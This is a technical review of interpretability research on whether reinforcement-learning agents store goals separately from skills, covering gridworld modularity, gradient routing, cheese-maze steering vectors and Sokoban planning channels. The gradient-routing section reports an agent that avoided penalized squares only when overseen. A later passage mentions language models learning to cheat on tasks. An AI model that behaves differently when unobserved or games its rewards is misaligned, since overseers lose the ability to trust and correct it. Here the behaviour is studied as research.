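A goal may need very few neurons, and the n-cut penalizes small modules. Suppose a network has a total volume of 1,000, and its goal part has a volume of 20, with half of that part's edge weight staying inside it. Separating the goal part gives an n-cut of 10/20 + 10/980, or 0.51. Dividing the network into equal halves might cut ten times as much weight but give an n-cut of only 100/500 + 100/500, or 0.4. Clustering into two groups would therefore leave the goal part inside one of the halves.

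Ranking parts by how much their removal reduces reward can also miss a small goal part. If the agent loses that part but falls back on a habit that leads to the same place, its reward hardly changes.

Goals that never varied in training are the hardest to find. If the coin is always on the right, the network can store "right" as a constant, for example in a neuron whose activation never changes. That neuron has zero covariance with every other neuron, so methods that group neurons by activity cannot assign it to a group. Mean and resample ablation leave its activation unchanged, and attribution patching gives it a score of zero. Biases are an even better place to store a constant, and the graphs that Filan and colleagues cluster leave biases out.

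Researchers could find the neuron by setting its activation to zero or to new values, but they would have to try this on every neuron without knowing which values to use. Moving the coin in test levels would not help if the actor ignores the coin.

Researchers could instead train the agent with the target in many places. The goal would then vary, leaving correlations to detect, but this training would also favor a separate representation of the target, so a boundary found in the new agent might not exist in the one that misgeneralized.

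## Modules in gridworld policies

Trained agents can divide into modules much like the eight-neuron policy in the previous section, which split more cleanly by movement axis than into goal and skill. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Anna Soligo, Pietro Ferraro and David Boyle trained small policies under a penalty that encourages modules, wrote an algorithm to find the modules, and altered them one at a time to see which abilities the agent lost.

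### Three small tasks and a penalty on distance

The agents learned three tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid environments. In the two-key task, the agent has to walk to one of two keys on a 4 by 4 grid, and an input specifies which one. In the obstacle task, it has to reach a goal square on a grid of the same size without hitting three moving obstacles. The third task is a 3D version of the obstacle task on a 3 by 3 by 2 grid.

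The agents receive the positions of objects relative to themselves, rather than images, and output a score for each direction of movement. An episode ends when the agent reaches the target, hits an obstacle, reaches the wrong key or exceeds 100 steps. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the average return equals the success rate.

Soligo and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, using separate networks for the actor and the critic, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Only the actor had the penalty, which adapts the distance penalty of Liu, Gan and Tegmark:

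λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1).

Here d is the length of the connection with weight w. Distances between neurons in adjacent layers range from 1, for a neuron directly below another, to about 1.41. Subtracting 0.95 from d makes the relative difference much larger, because the multiplier on |w| then ranges from 0.05 to about 0.46. Subtracting 1 would remove the penalty on the shortest connections. When the researchers tried this, the modules were very isolated from each other but matched poorly with the groups of neurons that were active together.

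The logarithmic penalty is smaller for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same total magnitude. With a multiplier of 1, the penalty is 2 log 2, or 1.39, for two weights of 1, and log 3, or 1.10, for a single weight of 2. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases. In these experiments, the logarithmic penalty produced more isolated modules than L1 for the same return.

The researchers phased in the penalty only after the first 20% of training, when the agents had learned something about the task. As in the earlier work, they periodically swapped neurons within a layer to shorten the strongest connections. After 4 million steps, they removed every weight below 1% of the largest in its layer, along with neurons that had hardly any connections left. They then trained the remaining network for another 2 million steps without the penalty, which recovered some of the lost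 performance.

### Why ordinary community detection fails

The researchers wanted an algorithm that sets the number of modules automatically, so they started from Louvain, which maximizes Q. In layered networks, Louvain tends to split modules that run from input to output, because Q's null model doesn't account for layers and so makes these modules look sparse. Louvain can also wrongly group an input with the first-layer neurons it feeds, because each input usually connects to many of them.

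To see the first problem, suppose a policy consists of two unconnected chains, each with an input, two hidden neurons and an output, joined by weights of 3, 1 and 3. Treating each chain as a module gives a Q of 0.5. Cutting each chain at its middle weight gives four groups and a Q of 0.61, so an algorithm that maximizes Q wrongly splits each chain in two.

Soligo and colleagues therefore used two other scores. The isolation of a module is

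I = inside / (inside + outside),

where "inside" is the total absolute weight of the connections within the module and "outside" is the total for connections that cross its border. The isolation of a whole grouping is the average over its modules, or 0 if there is only one. In the example, the two chains have an isolation of 1 and the four half-chains have 0.75, so this score prefers the right answer.

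The other score, correlation alignment, is the ARI between the groups found from the weights and the groups found from the neurons' activity. To find the activity groups, the researchers recorded activations over 10,000 episodes, calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons, and ran Louvain on the resulting graph.

Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Run Louvain on the weights without the input layer.
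2. Assign each input to the module to which it has the strongest connections.
3. Merge whichever pair of adjacent modules most increases the sum of isolation and ARI, and repeat until no merger increases it.

The table gives the results for the two-key task, averaged over ten training runs.

| Penalty strength λ | Isolation, ordinary Louvain | Isolation, adapted | ARI, ordinary Louvain | ARI, adapted |
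|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Some of this advantage is automatic because the adapted algorithm selects groupings by the same scores that the table reports. The rise with λ is more informative, but it may partly reflect sparsity. The researchers compared penalized networks with ordinary ones but not with shuffled copies, so their results cannot separate the effect of how the weights are arranged from the effect of how many remain. They also found that distance and neuron swapping mattered less for isolation at higher penalties, and suggest that a very sparse network has isolated pathways wherever its neurons are placed. Distance still mattered for the ARI, and its effect grew with the penalty.

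### Modules for movement axes

As the penalty increased, the policies separated into one module for each axis of movement. The separation appeared first in the later layers, while the modules still shared inputs. Neuron swapping also rearranged the inputs and outputs, placing the objects' horizontal coordinates next to the left and right actions, and likewise for the other axes. In the obstacle tasks, the modules eventually had no connections to each other.

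To test what the modules do, Soligo and colleagues either disabled a module by setting all its weights to −50 or negated it by reversing the sign of every weight. The table shows the results for three example networks.

| Network | Axis of the module | Reduction in actions on that axis | Return, intact | Return, module disabled | Return, module negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | Forward/backward | 83% | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
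| 3D obstacles | Left/right | 85% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 3D obstacles | Up/down | 72% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Two keys, strong penalty | Up/down | 95% | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Two keys, strong penalty | Left/right | 94% | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Two keys, weak penalty | Up/down | 91% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Two keys, weak penalty | Left/right | 42% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Disabling a module mostly removed movement along its own axis. In the strongly penalized two-key network, this held for both modules, which is a double dissociation between two capabilities. The weakly penalized network's modules were less cleanly separated, since disabling its left/right module reduced left and right actions by only 42%.

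Negating a module usually did more damage than disabling it, because the agent then moved the wrong way along an axis instead of not moving along it. For the 3D network, the researchers report that return fell by an average of 73% after negation and 36% after disabling, though the returns in the table imply about 40% for disabling. In the weakly penalized two-key network, however, negating either module did less harm than disabling it.

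The researchers also note that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the share of actions that ended in failure, and conclude that the remaining modules could still make decisions. However, episodes became much longer, which spread the failures over more actions. Measured by the return, which is the success rate, the share of unsuccessful episodes in the 3D network rose from 23% to between 47% and 60%.

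The drop in actions is also weaker evidence than it looks. A module for up and down includes the output neurons for those actions, and weights of −50 leading into an output will tend to suppress that action whatever the module's hidden neurons compute. That value is far outside the range the network encountered in training. Disabling only the hidden neurons, or replacing their activations with ordinary values, would better test whether they serve one axis. Soligo and colleagues expect that interventions on activations will be necessary in more complex networks, where modules are less independent.

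At the point where modules appeared, the penalty had reduced the return by an average of 11.4% in the obstacle task and 12.5% in its 3D version, but by only 0.8% in the two-key task. The networks at that point had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

Stronger penalties also made the obstacle policies rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, until the policies ignored the obstacles entirely. So a penalty meant to make a policy easier to interpret can remove part of the behaviour that researchers want to understand.

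The researchers also trained agents to play Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis, and found a single module. A network with 37 parameters, compared with 435 without the penalty, could still win every game. With so few connections left, the researchers could easily see that the policy relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so its position is a good substitute for the ball's, but a policy that relies on it could fail against an opponent that plays differently. New agents trained without this input performed only slightly worse. The flaw is more in the agent's beliefs (how it estimates where the ball is) than in its goal.

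### Where the goal enters

The two-key task is the only one of these in which the goal varies separately from the positions of the objects. The input that identifies the target key fed into both movement modules at every penalty strength. Each module therefore combines information about the goal with the skill of moving along one axis, so the modules do not separate goals from capabilities.

Suppose the red key is two squares left and one up, and the blue key is one square right and three up. If blue is the target, the left/right module has to use "one right" and ignore "two left", while the up/down module has to use "three up" and ignore "one up". Each module therefore needs information about which key is the target. A policy with a goal/capability boundary would instead choose the key in one place and pass a single pair of coordinates to the parts that steer.

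A policy would gain little here from a shared part that chooses the target. Choosing a horizontal coordinate and choosing a vertical one are separate calculations that share only the key's identity, so the shared part would itself split by axis, and the penalty would favour placing each half next to the outputs it serves. A shared part would be more useful if choosing the target took more work, for example if the agent had to infer from past events which key to seek.

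The scores would also be unlikely to reveal a boundary in a network this shallow. In the eight-neuron example, grouping by axis gives an isolation of 12/(12 + 8) = 0.6, while separating goal neurons from movement neurons gives 0, because every connection then crosses the boundary. The algorithm also assigns every input to an existing module, so the input for the key's identity has to join one of the movement modules, even if it feeds both equally.

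The experiment provides little evidence about agents that learn the wrong goal, because the researchers gave the agent its goal as an input. Anyone can retarget it by changing that input, and the network doesn't have to store a goal. In CoinRun and the cheese maze, by contrast, the agent had to learn from reward what to pursue. The networks were also tiny, with 64 hidden neurons in the actor, and the penalty probably induced much of the modularity. The method also groups whole neurons, so it could miss functions that use different combinations of the same neurons, which Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

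### Experts assigned to different targets

Designers can give a gridworld policy separate parts for different targets. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a 5 by 5 grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the training process recorded which square it had reached in only some episodes. In the others, it recorded only that the agent had reached one of the two. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to go to the diamond only when overseen.

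The policy has two networks, called experts, which both receive the whole state of the grid. A third network, the gate, produces a number Γ between 0 and 1, and the policy combines the experts' outputs as

Γ × (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) × (ghost expert).

A final layer turns the result into scores for the four moves. The agent received the same reward for reaching either square. When an episode ended at an identified diamond, the training update changed the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and pushed Γ towards 1. Episodes that ended at an identified ghost had the opposite effect. Episodes with an unidentified ending updated the whole network. This method, called gradient routing, controls which parts of a network learn from which data, while the whole network still runs as usual.

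After training, Cloud and colleagues fixed Γ at 1, which switches off the ghost expert. The agent then went to the diamond, even on grids where neither square was under oversight. It performed reasonably well even when each square had only a 1% chance of oversight during training. At 5%, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

An agent trained on all episodes, with a negative reward for reaching a ghost under oversight, learned to avoid those ghosts but walked to nearby ghosts that were not under oversight. Training only on episodes with identified endings did not produce the best behaviour when oversight was below 40%. The steered agent still stepped on the ghost when the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond, but otherwise almost never went towards it.

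With the gate but no routing, the experts did not reliably specialize. With routing but the gate fixed at 0.5, they partly specialized early in training, but on average this faded. So a small policy can have separate target-seeking parts, but here they depended on labels, an architecture with two parallel networks, and a training method that directed each kind of episode to one of the networks.

This split does not separate goals from capabilities either. Each expert has to find its own target and work out a route to it, so both contain navigation skills. Γ is the nearest thing to a separate goal setting, since changing this one number retargets the agent. But it only switches between two behaviours the agent has already learned, and could not send the agent to a third kind of square.

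Cloud and colleagues make a similar distinction between capabilities and dispositions. A capability is processing that a behaviour requires, such as detecting a red tile and finding the shortest path to it. A disposition is processing that determines which behaviour occurs, such as choosing the path to the red tile over the path to a blue one. They expect capabilities to be hard to separate, because good and bad behaviour often need the same skills, and speculate that dispositions would be easier. Removing a disposition has a different risk, because the remaining parts then control the agent in situations they did not control during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the reinforcement learning of language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. It confined much of the models' learned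 cheating on tasks to added neurons and then removed those neurons.

### Policies trained without a penalty

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure modularity in policies trained without a penalty or a modular design. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) comes closest. Gross and Spieker use a formal verification program to find every state that a trained policy can reach and that matters for a chosen safety property. They then correlate the neurons' activations over those states and group the neurons with ordinary Louvain, scored by Q. Comparing the groups for different sets of states shows how the network's activity changes between, for example, critical and non-critical decisions. Like other groups based on activity, these do not necessarily have separate functions.

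Other researchers look for specialized neurons without grouping them. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each neuron by how well its activation predicts whether the agent is doing well. A neuron scores high if it is usually either more active or less active than normal when the agent succeeds. The paper calls the highest-scoring neurons "RL skill neurons". A neuron could score high because it helps select the target, because it helps the agent reach it, or only because its activation reflects how well the agent is doing, so the score cannot distinguish a goal from a capability.

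Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied much larger recurrent agents, with about 6.5 million parameters, that had to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96 by 96 grid. They trained simple models to predict the agent's past and future positions from its 512 recurrent activations. Removing up to 90% of the recurrent weights during training left performance about the same and sometimes made positions easier to predict. This fits the idea that sparse networks are easier to interpret, but predicting a future position from the activations does not show that a separate part of the network represents it.

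Recent work still often builds the modules in. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) trained networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. They fixed the groups of neurons in advance, with one for the input, one for each action, and a few for internal state. They compared networks with no direct connections between the action and internal-state groups, networks with a few, and networks with a learning rule that discourages activity from leaking between groups. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the rule raised the average return over training by 65 to 87 compared with the same network without it. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the three kinds of network did about equally well. Because the groups were assigned to actions by design, these results show that modules can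 help an agent learn, but not which modules an agent would form on its own.

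## Goal signals in a maze-solving network

The gridworld policies were tiny, and an input specified which key the agent should seek. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied is far larger and learned what to pursue from reward alone. It heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, so something inside the network must determine which target it pursues.

### When the agent goes for the cheese

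Any two squares in these mazes have only one direct route between them. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually overlap at first, and Mini and colleagues call the square where they split the decision square. They analysed 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, where it was placed during training. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese would be right in 71.4% of these mazes.

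They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and tested it on mazes left out of the fitting. Three features raised the accuracy to 82.4%:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The smaller each of these was, the more likely the agent was to go for the cheese. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, compared with about 82% when either of the others was removed.

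The third feature is the most surprising, because an agent that prefers to get its reward sooner would count steps and ignore straight-line distance. An effect of visual closeness would suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. But the evidence for it is weak. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. When two of the researchers, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, they could drop the straight-line distance without losing any accuracy.

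Predicting the network's choices does not explain how it makes them. Grietzer and Turner favour an explanation based on shards, the context-activated motivations of shard theory, but they also sketch a single objective that might produce the two strongest effects. Under this objective, the agent would gain some value from being near the corner and a fixed amount from reaching the cheese, and would discount later value. They doubt such an objective would predict the agent's choices in detail.

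### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Each of the 128 channels about halfway through the network works as a coarse map of the image. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative values elsewhere.

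A channel could track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the eleven channels were tested by resample ablation, which replaced their activations with values from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese and the agent uses it, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, even though the walls differ, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent.

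| Channels replaced | Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | Most likely action changes at the decision square (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | Average change in action probabilities over all open squares (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | Average change in action probabilities over all open squares (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

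The result is clear at the decision squares but less clear over all open squares, because the cheese-tracking channels had more effect than random channels even when the cheese was in the same place. These channels may carry other information as well, or the researchers may have picked channels that strongly affect actions in general. Averaging over every square also hides large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

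Mini and colleagues found the channels by eye and did not measure how strongly they connect to each other. The channels may therefore have a distinct function without being a module in the structural sense.

### Moving the target by hand

The researchers then retargeted the agent by choosing a square in the maze and setting the activation at the matching position in channel 55's grid to +5.5. With this change to one of the layer's 32,768 activations, the agent often walked to the chosen region and ignored the real cheese.

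To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese from the mazes and calculated a normalized path probability for each square. If the direct route from the start to the square has t steps, and the policy gives the correct move at step i the probability p_i, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

The score is an average probability per step, so long and short routes are comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised it to 0.695.

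A score of 0.647 gives the agent about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move or pause, and a score of 0.695 gives it about a 2.6% chance. The agent can still arrive after a detour, but these scores do not mean that it reaches the target two times in three. The unmodified agent also scores fairly high on squares near the route to the top-right corner, because it already tends to go that way.

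Retargeting worked best near that route and became less reliable with distance. In a comment on the group's original post, one of the researchers informally estimated success rates of about 50% for targets in the top left and 14% for those in the bottom right. The edits still improved the scores on average at every distance. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also detect cheese by means other than the eleven channels.

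Mini and colleagues report that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed the whole layer at once with steering vectors, which are differences between the activations from two runs. To compute the cheese vector, they run the network on a maze with the cheese in it and again on the same maze without the cheese, with the agent at the starting square both times. Then

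cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). If the activations are (2, 5) after the agent moves to another square, subtracting the vector changes them to (1, 4). The rest of the network then runs as usual.

At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector just restores the activations of the maze without cheese. The researchers subtract the same vector at every other square, where this is no longer true, which makes the test informative. In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent instead, so the effect is specific to the cheese vector.

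Subtracting the vector often made the agent behave exactly as if the researchers had hidden the cheese, though not in every maze. The vector also worked in a different maze if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek the cheese more. Grietzer proposed that the vector controls whether the network registers cheese at a particular place, so removing that signal hides the cheese, but strengthening it adds little if the network already registers it.

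The top-right vector comes from a different pair of mazes. Turner took a maze, opened a path to its extreme top-right square, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector drew the agent to the corner, even in mazes where it would normally have stopped short. Subtracting the vector did not reduce the agent's tendency to go there, and Turner could not explain why.

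The top-right vector often worked in other mazes, but a vector from a small maze could send the agent to the middle of a large one. A small maze fills only part of the image, so its corner is probably nearer the image's centre. If so, the vector represents a position in the image more than a corner of the maze. In another maze, the vector seemed to make the agent go up and then right without quite reaching the corner.

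Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Large enough multiples of the top-right vector ruined the policy.

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such agents, with the cheese placed in a top-right region that ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. The cheese vector worked in all the other agents except the 1 by 1 agent, though the 2 by 2 result was ambiguous because that agent so rarely sought the cheese. The 1 by 1 agent never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. Its result supports the earlier argument that a network has little reason to store a target separately if the target never moves in training.

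### Channels that push the agent up or right

To find where the network turns the cheese's location into a direction to step, another researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall. The route to the cheese began with a step up in one maze and a step right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was one of the parts of the network that differed most between the two. Its activations added up to about 35 when the route to the cheese led up and to about 10 or less when it led elsewhere.

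Channel 73 did the same for steps to the right. The researcher looked at decision squares in large mazes where this channel's total was above 30. With the cheese in the training region, the agent went right 98% of the time, and going right always led to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent also went right 98% of the time, but going right led to the cheese in 33% of the mazes and to the corner in 65%. Channel 121 behaved almost identically for steps up. Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese in mazes like those in training. The comparison did not control for this, so it may explain part of the difference.

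The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. In 15.7% of the mazes it succeeded only with the channel off, and in 3.5% only with the channel on.

The experiment shows that the channel causes upward moves, but not that it encodes a preference for the corner. Because the agent starts at the bottom left, it seldom needs to go up to reach cheese at the bottom right, so almost anything that reduces upward moves should help. Turning off the channel might well hurt performance when the cheese is above the agent.

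Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes changed the agent's moves in many places, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. This suggests that cheese-seeking does not depend on a few channels in the last convolutional layer. But the test is flawed because some of these channels never come near zero in normal operation. One ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero may cause the spoofing that Li and Janson described.

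From these results, the researcher proposed that many parts of the network each respond to something in the maze and push the agent in some direction, and that the last layers add up these pushes. In this account, the agent goes to the corner when the pushes towards it outweigh those towards the cheese.

### A goal or a percept

These results could mean that the network holds a goal that researchers can change separately from its navigation skill. They could instead mean that the eleven channels hold a percept of where the cheese is, which feeds many parts that each promote movement in a particular direction and already combine the target with the route.

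The retargeting experiments are the best evidence that the network represents its goal separately. An edit to channel 55 contained no information about walls, yet the agent often found its way through the corridors to the new square. Activations from a maze with different walls also redirected the agent, so the network stores the target's position at least partly separately from the layout. Setting channel 55 to zero made cheese-seeking slightly weaker and had no other visible effect on behaviour. The cheese and top-right vectors also did not interfere when applied together.

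Later work on the same network supports the idea that the agent is heading for the corner and not just moving up out of habit. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the agent in a maze where a step left brought it closer to the corner and a step up did not. It went left with a probability of 96%. This is one maze, but the result contrasts with the behavior of the CoinRun actor, which kept moving right past the end of the level.

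The steering results fit a signal for where the cheese is better than a signal for how strongly the agent pursues it. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and adding it does nothing. Edited targets failed in the same places where real cheese often fails to attract the agent, far from the route to the corner. If the eleven channels set how strongly the agent pursues cheese, strengthening them should have made it take longer detours. The edits therefore seem to change the perceived location of the cheese, while other parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there.

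*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) gives further evidence that detecting the cheese and pursuing it are separate. It tested the agent in empty 15 by 15 mazes, using probes trained to predict from each layer's activations whether there was cheese. The probes were perfectly accurate at most layers, and in the layer that contains channel 55 they needed only one activation. But the cheese changed the agent's moves only when it was nearby. In the later layers, the cheese's effect on the activations faded once the agent was about four squares away along the diagonal.

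The largest effect was in the layer that feeds both the actor and the critic, so some of it may relate to the critic's estimate of future reward and not the choice of move. The study also did no interventions, and empty mazes are unlike anything in training. Trim and Grayston found a similar gap between detecting the cheese and pursuing it. In one maze, the area around the cheese strongly influenced the output, but the agent set off in the opposite direction.

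What the network treats as cheese may depend on its perception. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and found that it relied more on colour than on shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference and traced it to whether the agent had come to detect the object through the red, green or blue channel of the image. Training did not determine which channel this was. Part of such an agent's goal is in its detector, so changing the detector would change what the agent pursues.

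A commenter on the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that channels such as 42 and 88 also encode the cheese's position, but each seems to start its own pursuit of the cheese under slightly different conditions, which would make the channels gates to several small motivations. This fits the second reading, because the channels would still carry a percept and the motivations would be in whatever follows them.

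The channels that push the agent up or right fit both readings, because even a network with a perfectly separate goal would need late channels for "up" and "right" to turn its target into moves. The readings differ on whether those channels all push toward the same target at any one time. At a decision square where one direction leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, channels 121 and 73 should seldom both be high if the network first selects a target and then finds a route. They should often both be high if separate parts of the network push for different targets and the last layers add up the pushes.

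On balance, the evidence supports a partial separation between where the target is and how to get there, and the separate part looks more like a belief about the target's location than a goal. The experiments changed the agent's destination and left its route-finding largely intact, but they did not test the other half of a double dissociation by damaging its route-finding to see whether it still tried to reach the same destination.

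### Whether the task was too simple

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's analysis argued that the network was too weak to reveal much about how smarter agents make decisions. The commenter expected a stronger agent to look more like a planner with a single objective, and offered to bet at even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, a method that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Another commenter thought the simplicity of the task was a bigger problem than the size of the network. The first then predicted that even small changes in training, such as also placing the cheese in the bottom-right corner, would produce an agent that nearly always found it.

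Turner replied that the network did well at its own task. It found the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a version with a quarter as many channels per layer learned to do the same. Turner also doubted that more training of this kind would produce a planner, because a deep convolutional network cannot easily represent a search. The agent trained with the cheese in the top-right 15 by 15 squares still sometimes went to the corner, but Turner thought there was a good chance that placing the cheese at random throughout the maze would produce an agent that sought it more consistently.

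The objection limits how far the results generalize more than it undermines them. The mixture of targets clearly depends on training, since the 15 by 15 agent misses the cheese much less often than the 5 by 5 agent. But the cheese vector worked in both agents, so having a removable cheese signal does not depend on this particular mixture. A network with memory, or one trained on several kinds of target, might still choose its target in one place.

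*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* addresses this question in Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent has to collect up to three keys. Strongly negative activations marked the objects of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected them. A signal that changes when a target is no longer worth pursuing looks more like a goal than a map of the cheese does. But a collected object also disappears from its place in the image, so the signal could just represent the objects that are still visible there. Separating the two explanations would require a level in which an object stays visible after the agent has no further use for it.

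## Goals and planning in Sokoban and Craftax agents

The maze agent acts only on the current image, so findings about it may not apply to agents that plan ahead. Researchers have found planning inside networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, so they can use these networks to check whether an agent that searches for a route to a target stores its goal separately from the search.

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) study agents with the same design, a recurrent convolutional network called a DRC. It has three layers of 32 channels each. Each channel is a map of the grid,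 and the network updates it from one move to the next. The network runs through its layers three times before each move. It learned from reward alone, without a built-in search or model of the game.

Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, as a planner would. Making it wait six steps raised the share of levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3% at medium difficulty and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels.

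### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either answer could be "never". Since a probe might compute these answers itself, they also trained probes on the raw observation for comparison. The probes on the activations did far better, so the network had already computed much of the agent's future path.

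The predicted moves formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network started a route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one or assigned the box to a different target. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving, which suggests the agent used the time to improve its plan.

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. A probe has a vector of weights for each possible answer, and adding that vector to the activations at a square pushes the network towards that answer. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size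 for comparison.

| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These edits change the agent's plan but not its goal, since the boxes still end up on targets. Someone who saw only the agent's first few steps could easily mistake such an edit for retargeting.

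### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels hold the plan, so it can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 represent box pushes in one direction, 10 represent the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. A high activation at a square in a "push right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

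Some channels represent moves due within about ten steps, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network can therefore plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

Kernels, the small grids of weights that connect channels, build the paths. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a corridor and a target is in column 6. The agent must push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. Kernels that respond to the image activate the "push right" channel at the box, in column 2, and just before the target, in column 5. Other kernels then extend the path forwards from column 2 to column 3 and backwards from column 5 to column 4. The forward kernel would also extend the path to column 6, but a negative signal from the target prevents this.

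The kernels that turn paths around corners are weaker than those that extend them straight, so paths tend to continue straight. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along a blocked path until the path disappears. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so the strongest path usually remains.

To test the account of blocked paths, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network then planned a path straight through the wall. In a larger test drawn from 512 levels, the same edit prevented a path from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The lower figure is less surprising given that negative activations in short-term channels also help to choose between competing paths.

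The researchers also used their understanding of the kernels to improve the agent. It had trained on 10 by 10 grids, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they reached their targets. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve a 40 by 40 version of one level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows the network stuck in a loop on such a level with that factor, so 1.2 is probably correct.

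This edit changes a capability and leaves the goal intact, the reverse of the maze experiments. A double dissociation in Sokoban would also require changing the goal without harming planning.

### Ablating path channels and target channels

To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues ablated groups of channels and measured how much the share of solved levels fell.

| Channels ablated | Number | Fall in solve rate |
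|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

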